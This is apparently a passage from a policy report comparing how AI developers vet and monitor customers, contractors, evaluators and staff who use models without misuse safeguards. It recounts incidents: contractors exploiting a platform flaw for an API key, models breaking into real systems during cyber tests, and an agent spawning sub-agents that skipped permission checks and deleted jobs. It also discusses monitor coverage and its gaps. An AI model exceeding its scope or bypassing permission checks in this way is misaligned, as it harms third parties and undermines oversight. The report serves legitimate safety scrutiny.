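| Oversight | Other safeguards still apply; approval does not include deletion of records | Monitoring of all tool use; alerts mainly about the model's behavior |

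OpenAI may well vet its staff more thoroughly than it vets outside security workers. An employer can interview people, check references and watch how they work for years, while an ID check confirms little more than a name. OpenAI's staff screening could be much more thorough than anything the bank's contact goes through, or it could be the ordinary check companies run on new hires.

The rules for outsiders and staff differ most clearly on justifying access. The bank has to describe its plans to someone at OpenAI and correct the description if the plans change. OpenAI has published nothing to indicate that its engineers must give a comparable explanation before using a model without its cyber classifiers. The safety case covers why a job is safe to run, but not why a particular engineer needs that access.

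OpenAI has published no end date for either group's access. Its terms for outsiders let it end access at any time and require customers to report changes, but they set no fixed term after which customers must reapply. In this one respect, the public rules for outsiders fall short of the time-bound access for staff described in one of the Future of Life Institute's survey options.

Oversight depends largely on whether OpenAI keeps records. Some business customers have an arrangement called Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI doesn't store what they send or receive. Trusted access doesn't include this by default, so OpenAI would normally be able to look back at what the bank's analysts did. For its own staff, OpenAI has described logging who gets access and monitoring what models do with tools, but it hasn't said whether anyone reviews employees' requests for signs of harmful intent.

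The consequences also differ. The bank has to indemnify OpenAI, while an employee who misused a model would probably lose his job and could face prosecution. That would deter most people, though perhaps not someone who was about to resign or wanted to help a terrorist group.

### Outsiders with "employee-like access"

OpenAI has directly compared outsiders with its employees once, in September 2026, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to internal company systems. On November 16 the company signed agreements with four AI safety research organizations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the evaluators get some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including versions of models saved during training, source code and monitoring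 systems, depending on what each evaluation needs.

Critics say this falls well short of the promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told reporters that none of the evaluators could see the company's internal Slack and that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators have to involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

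These evaluators work under far stricter limits than an ordinary employee appears to, at least for conversations and documents. Some of that strictness is defensible, because an outsider could leak trade secrets to a competitor. It is unclear whether the evaluators will learn much about how OpenAI grants exemptions to its staff. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. One of the plan's four claims, as Mowshowitz quotes it, is that models have not attempted subversion in internal use. Apollo could confirm that without learning which employees had a model with its misuse safeguards off, or why.

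## Anthropic's written rules for exempt users and for its own staff

From October 2024 to February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy applied the same deployment rules to employees and customers. Anthropic then rewrote the policy and dropped the wording about employees. It has since published more about how outside organizations get exemptions. It has also described in some detail how it monitors its models inside the company, but most of that detail concerns misbehavior by the model rather than by the person using it.

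### How an outside organization gets an exemption

Anthropic switched on its first classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. They were part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stronger tier of safeguards. At the same time, Anthropic set out a way for customers to get exemptions.

If the virologist's university applies for an exemption, it must have a legitimate business need that the classifiers would interfere with. Anthropic then manually checks whether the organization is legitimate, whether it complies with Anthropic's policies, and how it handles information security. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) adds that exemptions go to organizations with which the company has an established relationship. A laboratory that had never used Claude might therefore fail because Anthropic would have no record to examine.

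Approval doesn't necessarily remove every classifier. The exemptions are "targeted", and Anthropic keeps monitoring the users and reserves the right to turn the classifiers back on if it identifies potential misuse or use outside the exemption's scope. Continued monitoring matters because a check at application can't catch someone whose plans change afterwards.

These criteria apply to the organization, and at first an exemption could cover all of a large company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, describes two changes from November 2025. Large organizations now get exemptions for individual employees who "demonstrably require" them, although Anthropic still reviews security for the organization as a whole. Anthropic also began to assess whether an organization's activities, or its plans for Claude, could substantially increase the overall risk of harm. Presumably,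 Anthropic could now turn down a company with a real business need and good security if its work is too dangerous.

The second change is close to Anthropic's original plan. According to its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), in October 2024 the company intended to judge partners on their trustworthiness and on how beneficial their use of the model would be. The three checks it published in May 2025 covered trustworthiness but not benefit.

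### Who has exemptions

By February 2026, one major life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other people outside government had them. If the company used its full allowance, it would account for more than nine in ten exempt users outside government. The quality of Anthropic's vetting would then depend heavily on one review and on how the company chose its 10,000 people. Anthropic redacted parts of its account of these exemptions for public safety, and the public version does not specify whether an employee has to demonstrate the need to Anthropic or only to the employer.

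Government users have a different route through Claude Gov, a version of Claude that Anthropic trained to refuse less in classified work. It runs on isolated networks that the US government has accredited. Anthropic doesn't require classifiers there and instead relies on the government's security clearances, which involve initial and continued vetting. Anthropic is willing to serve as many authorized users as it has capacity for, and notes that millions of people hold such clearances.

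In Anthropic's tests, the Claude Gov model cooperated significantly more often with tasks that would ordinarily count as misuse, and in some cases the change went beyond what the company intended. Anthropic also says it does not currently monitor how people use Claude Gov. The government may well keep its own logs, but Anthropic could not check them itself. Claude Gov's users are therefore a large group of outsiders who face fewer refusals, no required classifiers and no oversight by the developer.

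Anthropic has considered that an attacker might exploit an exemption by getting approved as a customer or by stealing an approved customer's API key (the credential that lets the customer's software use the model). It pays outside firms to watch for leaked keys, particularly from exempt organizations. In May 2025 it called this kind of attack unlikely overall. By February 2026 it had revised this to unlikely "though not implausible", and said it expected to grant more exemptions over time.

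Anthropic now gives less priority to running offline classifiers over past traffic, because the results weren't "actionable enough". Later checks matter most for exempt users, since nothing blocks their requests at the time. Anthropic still lists ongoing monitoring of trusted customers among its protections, so it may use a separate system for them, but the public report doesn't describe one.

### The trusted-user criterion, and whom it covered

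The trusted-user criterion in the 2025 policy required Anthropic to establish "criteria for determining when it may be appropriate" to share a model with reduced safeguards, and to get "equivalent levels of assurance" from other controls. The criteria didn't have to be identical for all users, so Anthropic could check a pharmaceutical company and a government laboratory in quite different ways.

The criterion itself didn't mention employees, but other parts of the policy did. In version 2.0, Anthropic (2024) defined deployment standards as measures to ensure safe use by external users and by "internal users (i.e., our employees)". According to its summary of the changes in that version, systems open to the general public had to pass intensive red-teaming, while for internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted users, Anthropic would instead require a combination of access controls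 and monitoring.

Anthropic's written rules allowed both the engineer and the virologist to work without the public's safeguards. The company had to control and monitor the access of both, but it could choose different controls for each.

Anthropic published much less evidence that it met this standard for staff. Its May 2025 report addressed the trusted-user criterion by citing a two-sentence section on access controls, which concerns users with business needs. The report also listed seven ways someone might get sustained help with a weapon. One was exploiting an exemption, which the report discussed only for customers, and two involved stealing the model's weights. The list did not include an employee asking a helpful-only model for help. The unredacted version may have covered that case, since Anthropic kept the details of its threat models internal.

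One rule may have favored Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic filters the data that customers use to train its models further, and tests whether the resulting model has lost its safeguards. It allowed exceptions only for extremely low-risk cases "that involve company personnel", but the policy didn't specify whether that meant Anthropic's employees or the customer's.

Anthropic narrowed its rules on protecting model weights from theft in the same month. Version 2.2 of the policy no longer required ASL-3 security to stop "sophisticated insiders", meaning insiders who have lasting access to the systems that process weights or who can request temporary access. Anthropic argued that the main danger was many people gaining access to a model without safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It thought the few employees capable of stealing a model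 did not change the risk much.

The argument is reasonable, because a large group is more likely than a small team to include someone who wants to build a weapon, but it depends on the team staying small. It also has little bearing on helpful-only access, since an employee who already has an unrestricted model doesn't need to steal one.

### What version 3.0 kept

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, is a complete rewrite. It removes the definition that covered employees and the detailed requirements for each safety level, because Anthropic had come to think that listing specific controls was "overly rigid".

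Anthropic has kept one clause of its trusted-user criterion. Its plan for models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons includes "access controls for trusted users with exemptions to classifier guards". Anthropic promises to keep its measures at least as robust over time and to publish updates in its Risk Reports, but it no longer promises to demonstrate that the access controls provide equivalent assurance. A customer's exemption therefore still has a basis in the policy, but readers can judge how good the controls are only from what Anthropic puts in the Risk Reports.

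Version 3.0 addresses malicious employees in its recommendations for the whole industry, which are separate from Anthropic's own plans and which the company says it can't commit to following on its own. One recommendation is that once AI could compress two years of recent AI progress into one, a developer should make a strong argument that "even malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" would not get significant help in causing a catastrophe. The developer would have to account for internal tools that are less restricted than its products. Anthropic expects this to require an internal usage policy, with controls strong enough to restrict all employees and contractors, including the chief executive.

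This is stricter than the old criterion because it assumes that the employee is malicious and has as much access as anyone in the company. But Anthropic commits to following recommendations of this kind only in certain circumstances, for instance if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Its own plan for that stage focuses more on monitoring people than restricting them. Anthropic aims to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for problems, including concerning behavior by insiders.

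At lower capability levels, the recommendations hardly apply to employees. For chemical and biological weapons, a developer should argue that using its "product surfaces" or stealing its weights wouldn't make people significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. An engineer who asks an internal helpful-only model about a pathogen is arguably doing neither.

Anthropic had updated the policy three more times by the end of May 2026, reaching version 3.3. In its notes on those updates, it doesn't mention trusted users or staff access to models. It says it clarified the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, revised the threshold for novel weapons, and gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that works alongside the board, new powers over outside review.

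Version 3.0 provides even less basis for cybersecurity exemptions. In 2024 Anthropic said it would consider tiered access for models with advanced hacking abilities, and it now does something similar by giving vetted users access to Mythos. But version 3.0 has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, and its clause on trusted users is in the part about chemical and biological weapons.

The rewrite may also make it harder for employees to object. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. When the policy covered employees as users, someone could have reported a colleague's access to an unrestricted model without adequate controls as a breach. It would now be harder to argue that such access broke the policy.

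### What staff may use unrestricted models for

In the February report, Anthropic says it uses its helpful-only models to measure dangerous capabilities in fields such as biology, produce training data for classifiers, and simulate users with dangerous knowledge in automated tests. It says it doesn't generally use them in Claude Code, its coding tool, or for ordinary advice.

This list is narrower than Kwon and Casper's account of internal research would suggest. It covers purposes rather than people, so presumably an engineer who trains classifiers would qualify and one who works on billing would not. But Anthropic doesn't say how many people have access, which teams they belong to or who approves them, and the word "generally" leaves room for exceptions. It presents the limits as a way to deny the model opportunities for sabotage, not to keep dangerous answers from employees who don't need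 them.

Anthropic would have to enforce any limit on topics from outside the model. It found that the helpful-only variant of Claude Opus 4.6 rarely refused requests, even when its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) told it to. The few refusals involved subjects such as suicide methods and the handling of model weights. If a manager gave the classifier team this model and instructed the model to discuss only influenza, the manager couldn't rely on it to refuse a question about anthrax.

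Anthropic is much more specific about staff access to the model weights. A second employee has to approve each request, and only devices that Anthropic has approved and manages can connect to systems containing the weights. Employees with privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. Anthropic also planned in 2024 to require a justification for access, and to grant it only temporarily and with the fewest permissions possible.

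The two-person rule also covers "other sensitive resources", which might include the use of helpful-only models, but the public report doesn't settle that.

### How Anthropic monitors its staff

Anthropic gives the most detail about Claude Code, because it is the most widely used internal tool through which its models can take consequential actions. For more than 90% of employees, a second Claude model reviews at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude Code produces, along with the earlier steps in the same task. It flags roughly 10,000 cases a week. Another model discards common false alarms, and a separate tool summarizes the rest. A researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

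In early tests, the monitor caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks that Anthropic had designed to be subtle, and 98% to 100% of those in two smaller sets from outside researchers. But Anthropic hadn't tested the whole process from the first alarm to the human reader. The attacks were also cases of a model misbehaving, so the results don't show whether the monitor would detect an employee using the model to plan something harmful.

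There are other gaps. A fairly small minority of employees have opted out, for example because they use Claude Code with customer data that needs stronger privacy protection. Automatic monitors don't cover every internal tool. Some autonomous coding agents run outside a sandbox, and employees occasionally run small prototype agents from their own development environments "without further supervision", usually with restricted permissions. Claude Code asks users to approve unfamiliar commands, but Anthropic found this review weak because people get used to approving harmless commands. It would not protect against a user with bad intentions, who would be approving his own requests.

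Two other systems address employee misuse more directly. Anthropic's security team monitors its servers and devices for outside attackers and "malicious human insiders". Anthropic also has automatic systems that screen for particular kinds of misuse, such as bioweapons development, and says they run "heavily but not universally on internal traffic". An engineer who asked Claude how to culture a dangerous virus might well set one off. But Anthropic describes these automatic systems in a single sentence, and an outsider can't tell whether they cover the helpful-only variants, where they would be most useful but would also raise the most false alarms.

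When Anthropic wrote that sentence in February, its contractors had been chatting with its models without biological classifiers since the previous May. The gap lasted until April, according to The Next Web. It is unclear whether Anthropic counted those chats as internal traffic. If it did, "not universally" understated the gap.

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on August 14, covering the period to July 15. In it, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low, as The Next Web reported. It also disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it has no plans to release. Customers can't apply for an exemption on a model that Anthropic doesn't offer, so evaluators are the only outsiders whose access to such a model could be compared with that of staff.

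### Customers, government users and staff on the four tests

The table uses Anthropic's public documents up to the February 2026 Risk Report. Government users have their own column because Anthropic checks them very differently from other customers.

| Test | Exempt companies | Claude Gov users | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Anthropic reviews the organization's legitimacy, security and record | US government security clearance | Clearance levels exist; no public link to unrestricted models |
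| Justification | A business need; at large organizations, a need for each exempt employee | Government authorization; no separate case to Anthropic | A list of purposes; no public rule on individual need |
| Scope | Targeted exemptions; no stated end date | Isolated government networks | Generally not in Claude Code or for ordinary advice; no stated end date |
| Oversight | Ongoing monitoring; Anthropic can restore the classifiers | No monitoring by Anthropic | Sampled monitoring of Claude Code; misuse screens on much internal traffic |

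Anthropic probably knows more about its own staff than about any of the 10,000 people at the life sciences company, whom it may never have dealt with individually. It seems to sort employees by clearance, since it promises to share unredacted Risk Reports with "regular-clearance staff". If it also used those levels to decide who could have helpful-only models, it might vet staff more strictly than customers. Stix and colleagues recommended something similar.

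Anthropic's standards for justifying access are more alike for customers and staff than OpenAI's are. A customer needs a business reason, and the purposes Anthropic lists for helpful-only models are all ones that a model with its refusals intact would serve badly. Since November 2025, Anthropic has also required large customers to limit exemptions to the employees who need them, but it has not published the same rule for itself.

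Oversight is harder to rank. Anthropic monitors its staff's coding but doesn't monitor Claude Gov users at all. Whether it monitors staff more closely than exempt companies is unclear, because it has published very little about how it monitors those companies. Anthropic has said it can turn the classifiers back on if a customer steps outside the agreed scope. It has not described a similar step for an employee, though it could presumably cut off the person's access the same day.

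## Anthropic's contractors, who worked for eleven months without biological classifiers

Developers pay many people to chat with their models and rate the answers, then use the ratings to train later versions. Many of the people who do this on Anthropic's "human feedback platforms" are contractors. Anthropic introduced its blocking classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025 but did not run them on any traffic from these platforms until April 2026. During that time, roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges with the models.

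Anthropic disclosed the gap in the chemical and biological weapons section of its August 2026 Risk Report. Most of the press led with the report's higher misalignment rating, but The Next Web thought the gap was more serious.

The contractors had access without classifiers, but the models themselves could presumably still refuse requests. Any unfinished versions on the platforms may have refused less than the released ones.

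### A setting meant for internal use

Normally, when someone asks for help with a biological weapon, the classifier blocks the answer and the system records a flag that a reviewer can follow up. Anthropic had a setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off the blocking. Traffic from the human feedback platforms carried this setting, which also stopped the system from recording flags. Flagged traffic therefore "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms", as Anthropic put it.

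The missing records probably explain why the gap lasted so long. If the blocking alone had been off, the platforms would have produced many flags for answers that had gone through anyway, and someone might have asked why. Because the recording was off too, reviewers saw no flags, just as they would have if no contractor had asked a dangerous question. Anthropic still had raw transcripts but no particular reason to search them.

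It is unclear who applied the setting to the platforms, or whether that person knew it also stopped the recording. There could be an innocent explanation, since a company may well think of rating work as internal because it takes place on the company's own tools and helps to build its models. Anthropic's software treated the contractors as insiders, although Anthropic hadn't vetted them itself.

### What the vendors checked

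The vendors decided who could do the work, and Anthropic wrote that many of them "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is its label for the less demanding of its two chemical and biological threats, in which individuals or small groups with limited resources try to obtain known kinds of weapon. The classifiers exist largely to stop these people. Anthropic presumes that well-resourced groups could already make known weapons and would gain little from AI. Many vendors therefore couldn't have screened out the people whom a model without the classifiers would help most.

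In a footnote, Anthropic added that before April 2026 a threat actor could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Red-teaming would suit someone with bad intentions because red-teamers are supposed to ask for dangerous material, whereas a supervisor might have found it odd if a labeller comparing travel itineraries kept asking about anthrax.

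The vast majority of the 50,000 contractors could hold open-ended conversations rather than only rate a fixed set of answers. The average was about 2,660 exchanges per person, though a minority of heavy users may account for much of the total.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because the conversations were mostly short. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, Anthropic reasons that meaningful help with a biological weapon takes repeated interaction over weeks. That is a fair point about most contractors, but one with thousands of exchanges could have returned to the same subject in many short conversations.

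Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, also doubts the premise. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), he argues that a person trying to make a weapon may be stuck on only one or a few specific problems, and that a single interaction could solve one of them. He still thinks it is reasonable for now that Anthropic rates the overall biological risk as low but not negligible, because very few people want to make such weapons.

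### The review of old transcripts

After it discovered the gap, Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message that people had sent during the affected period, with instructions to flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Removing those from Anthropic's own teams left 440, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026), a French press account. All but 62 of these came from red-teaming exercises.

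| Source of the transcripts | Flagged as high risk | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same infrastructure | 757 | None reported |
| Red-teaming exercises | 378 | Random sample of 30 |
| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |

The staff who read the 92 transcripts found no clearly concerning misuse, but they judged a handful of conversations potentially dual-use, meaning that the information could serve either legitimate research or a weapon.

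This is fairly good evidence against casual misuse. If hundreds of contractors had noticed that the biology filter was off and experimented, some of their conversations should have been among the 62. It is much weaker evidence against misuse by someone who took the job to exploit the access.

The red-teaming transcripts are the main reason. Anthropic named red-teaming as a way to get access, yet staff read only 30 of the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts, or about 8%, assuming the sample came from those 378. If a malicious red-teamer had written five of the 378, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about 66% of the time. With ten, it would have missed them all about 43% of the time. A reader who did open one might not have recognized it, because red-teaming transcripts normally contain requests for weapon recipes. Clubic describes the red-teamers as internal teams, which would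 make this less of a worry, but Anthropic's footnote implies that vendors hired red-teamers too.

The first stage could also have missed dangerous exchanges. Sonnet 5 apparently screened only what people asked, not what the models answered, so a harmless-looking question that drew a dangerous answer might have passed. Neither The Next Web nor rud.is gives an error rate for Sonnet 5, and even a low rate could mean many errors across 133 million exchanges. According to rud.is, the review covered only the transcripts Anthropic had retained, so it would have missed any that had been deleted.

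A contractor could have split a harmful project into harmless-looking questions and asked them on different days. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models, partly because someone developing a biological weapon may never send a single request that looks harmful on its own. If Sonnet 5 judged each transcript separately, the review could have missed such a project. Reviewing each contractor's transcripts together would have been a better test.

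Even a perfect review would have come too late to stop a contractor who got a dangerous answer in June 2025, because the contractor would have had at least ten months to use it before the review took place.

### Contractors who obtained an API key

In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, which they used to reach models outside their assigned work. This access remained open for several weeks. For roughly two of those weeks it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which the company had not released publicly and which was running there without blocking biological classifiers.

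Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The contractors did not get model weights or customer data, or breach the company's core networks. Their access ran through the vendor environment, separately from the customer API.

Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic rated the risk from this incident as low and reviewed the logs to confirm it. He agrees that the contractors probably weren't working on biological weapons. He would worry far more about distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers to train another model. A distilled copy could have some of the original's dangerous knowledge without its safeguards.

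The classifier gap shows only that malicious people could have passed the vendors' screening, whereas in this incident people who had passed it deliberately broke the limits on their work. Anthropic's 90-minute response to the tip was good, but nobody at the company had noticed the access in the preceding weeks.

### The February rating, corrected

Anthropic published its previous Risk Report in February 2026, while the classifiers were still off on the platforms. It rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and listed "manual vetting of users with classifier guard exemptions" among the protections behind that rating.

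That protection covered the customers who had applied for exemptions. The largest could exempt up to 10,000 people. About five times as many contractors accidentally had access to the same kind of exemption, and Anthropic had not manually vetted any of them. The company now says that the February document "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and has changed its assessment of the risk at that time to low.

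One step on a verbal scale is hard to interpret, particularly as Mowshowitz doubts that the terms have strict definitions. Anthropic's other conclusion is more useful: the discovery suggests "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Mowshowitz thinks this is the right thing to worry about, and points out that such mistakes tend to last a long time and affect a great many people. If someone told him they had got past the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had found a route without a classifier rather than a jailbreak.

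All of these figures come from Anthropic, and no outsider appears to have checked them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an external review of the August document but did not.

### The labeller and the virologist

Suppose that in June 2025 the virologist's university applied to Anthropic for an exemption from the biology classifier, and that in the same week a vendor hired a labeller to rate Claude's answers.

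Anthropic would have vetted the university and might have turned it down, whereas the labeller had to satisfy only the vendor. Some vendors may have screened people properly, since Anthropic criticised "many" of them, not all. But the labeller would have got the access whichever vendor hired him.

The university also had to justify its request. The labeller gave no reason for his access, because he hadn't asked for it and Anthropic apparently didn't know he had it. Some contractors, such as red-teamers testing refusals, could have given a good reason, but someone rating answers about spreadsheets could not.

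The virologist's exemption would have been limited in scope and revocable, whereas the labeller's access covered all his traffic on the platform for as long as he worked there, up to eleven months. Nobody had consciously granted the labeller's exemption, so nobody had set an end date.

Exempt customers and the labeller differed least on oversight, but the difference was still large. Anthropic said it kept monitoring exempt customers. It kept transcripts of what the labeller asked, but did not systematically search them for biological misuse until after the gap in classifier coverage had closed.

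The labeller therefore did not face identical criteria, and nothing in his case could have provided equivalent assurance. An unusually thorough background check might have made up for the missing log review, for example, but many vendors didn't do one. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy required equivalent assurance for trusted users, but the company seems never to have considered whether the contractors were trusted users, so it didn't apply the rule to them.

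The missing classifiers were one company's error, not a decision to hold contractors to a lower standard. Anthropic says it disclosed its failures partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gaps. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so outsiders can't tell whether those companies' contractors are in the same position.

### What the case reveals about employees

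Anthropic recruits its own employees and presumably checks them more carefully than many of its vendors checked contractors, so the vendors' weak screening is not evidence that Anthropic's staff screening is weak.

Anthropic had built the setting for internal use, so the company must have intended some internal work to run without blocking. If the setting worked the same way everywhere, the employees who did that work left no classifier flags either. It isn't known how many employees had the setting, who could turn it on, or whether anyone had to approve it.

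In the review, 757 of the 1,197 flagged transcripts came from Anthropic's own teams. Most of these probably came from legitimate work on the classifiers. But staff read every flagged transcript from contractors outside red-teaming. If Anthropic set the 757 aside because its own staff had written them, it treated employees more leniently than contractors, even when it was looking for misuse. Reading the 757, or a random sample, would have taken modest extra work.

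The same Risk Report describes an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log. According to rud.is, the employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because of the deletions. It thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but can't confirm this without a log. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the permission bypass, but its offline monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of such clusters.

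Where the monitoring does apply, its coverage varies widely. One monitor reads a quarter of the potentially consequential tool calls made through common coding tools, 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models use tools, and, inconsistently, 0.02% of everything else. Researchers review about 50 cases a week by hand, up from about 20 in February. According to rud.is, the system can be disabled in simple ways that Anthropic describes only in the unredacted version.

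An employee who asked a model about growing a virus, without using tools, would fall into the last category. At a rate of 0.02%, the monitor would have only about a one-in-ten chance of reading any of 500 such messages. The monitor also mainly checks for models that deceive their users or sabotage their work, and a model that answered his question would have done neither. Anthropic's separate screens for bioweapons misuse might catch him, if they covered the software he was using.

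In late August, Anthropic said it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of agents that run on its frontier models. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes controls that Anthropic is still building to stop employees from "accidentally" running agents with weaker protections. These controls would help with the cluster incident, and might have caught the setting on the feedback platforms if Anthropic had applied them there. They would do less to stop an employee from turning the protections off on purpose, unless someone else had to approve the change.

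## Testing with safeguards off, by staff and by outside evaluators

Anthropic's contractors worked without biological classifiers because of a mistake. Developers also switch classifiers off on purpose to measure what a model can do, and they let a few outside organizations do the same. After three such tests went wrong in the summer of 2026, the organizations involved published more than usual about who had access and on what terms.

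### Three tests in the summer of 2026

In July, OpenAI was internally testing several models on a benchmark of hacking ability when the models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI (2026), the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never meant to release. OpenAI had switched off the production classifiers that stop high-risk cyber activity and had reduced the models' own refusals of cyber requests. For cyber requests, the staff running the test therefore had something close to a helpful-only model.

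OpenAI wrote that it had "intentionally not enabled" its deployment safeguards because the test was about cyber vulnerabilities. It didn't say who made the decision or which employees could run a model without them. After the break-in, it deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted researchers' access to it.

Anthropic searched its own records in response and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that three Claude models had entered the real systems of three organizations. The models were working in a test environment belonging to Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity tests for both Anthropic and OpenAI. The classifiers and the usual misuse monitoring were off, but the models still had their safety training. Anthropic specified that they were not helpful-only versions, so this was classifier-free access. Anthropic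 seems to have chosen to turn the safeguards off itself, since it routinely runs capability tests without the safeguards it applies to its released models. It stopped all cyber evaluations on July 23, the day it began the search.

A later search of roughly 481 million transcripts found a fourth case, from January, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* (2026). All four happened in environments that the same partner had built. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that one of its models also got into a real website during one of Irregular's tests, again with lowered safeguards.

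The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had more control over its access than Irregular appears to have had. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI can disable the developers' cyber classifiers itself as a "trusted testing partner". It did so for 122 runs in late July and also chose to give the models internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI counted, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI found no evidence of real harm.

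AISI's security team noticed the activity through general monitoring, and AISI ended the runs within an hour. It also withdrew its staff's access to the most capable models. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that AISI disabled the tested models for all users later that day.

AISI admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access when testing weaker models and had been too slow to reconsider. Its testers will now have to justify internet access each time. AISI announced no similar rule for switching off the classifiers, so switching them off may still be its normal practice in cyber tests. OpenAI said it would review how it assesses evaluators' requests for lowered safeguards.

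Measuring a model's full ability is a good reason to lift the safeguards, but none of the accounts describes a check on whether each tester needed the access.

When AI models attacked Hugging Face that July, its security team at first had no exemption from misuse safeguards. Forrester's *An AI security facepalm* points out that the attacking models had reduced safeguards while the defenders faced restrictive ones. The defenders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own machines, and analyzed more than 17,000 events in hours. OpenAI then brought Hugging Face into its trusted access program.

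### Anthropic's rules for running a test

On August 31, Anthropic asked every organization that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- The test runs in a hardened sandbox, by default with no internet access, and the tester verifies this before each evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester first work out whether they can reliably detect and halt a model that goes out of scope.
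- Before a run, the tester has the model probe the sandbox for weaknesses under close human supervision, and confirms that the task is solvable.
- Every prompt lists the targets, the permitted actions and the limits on network use, and phrases them as instructions.
- A live monitor that has the scope of the exercise follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model breaks the scope, the monitor alerts a human and ends the run.

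Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally. This is probably the clearest example of identical criteria for staff and outsiders in any developer's published rules. It also changes Anthropic's earlier practice, which it admitted was generally to review only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact. But the only public evidence that its staff comply is its own statement.

The practices set rules for running a test but don't restrict who may run it. An engineer at Anthropic and one at Irregular would both have to seal the sandbox and write down the scope. Neither would have to pass a background check, explain why they personally needed the model, or give up access on a set date. The monitor wouldn't catch a dishonest tester either, because it compares the model's behavior with the stated scope, and a tester who wanted a working attack for personal use could include it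 in that scope.

The rules also cover only cybersecurity, so they exclude Anthropic's human-run biology tests. At least at first, they did not cover the vetted companies that use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards, because Anthropic was still writing companion practices for those companies.

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its pre-release models, but paused its internal ones only "briefly", perhaps because repairing its own environments was quicker than agreeing on new rules with several partners. Both kinds of testing had resumed by the end of August.

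### The GovAI criticism and what the companies admit

*We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports on a press briefing that two researchers from the think tank GovAI gave in Washington on September 29. One of them, Alan Chan, said that models inside the companies haven't necessarily gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He thought that running with cyber safeguards off and doing too little red-teaming had potentially contributed to some of the recent incidents, though he didn't point to a specific case. He also suggested that the tests companies publish before a release may not represent how they have used the model.

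Chan was lead author on a paper published the day before, whose coauthors included OpenAI's chief scientist and a cofounder of Anthropic.

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admits that it had not extended the safeguards on its public products to all internal evaluations. It had been monitoring models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not in the evaluations that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had by then improved its monitors using what it learned from the investigation.

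Anthropic similarly admitted that its models had run without the classifiers and monitoring it uses to prevent misuse. It said the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behavior.

Chan's point is stronger for monitors than for classifiers. A test of hacking ability can't measure much if a classifier blocks every attack. But a monitor can record what happens and alert someone without affecting the score, so neither company had a good reason to go without one.

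However, the admissions are about monitoring the models, not the employees who test them. An employee running one of these tests could have kept a dangerous result for himself, and neither company says in its account whether anyone would have checked.

### Government institutes and METR

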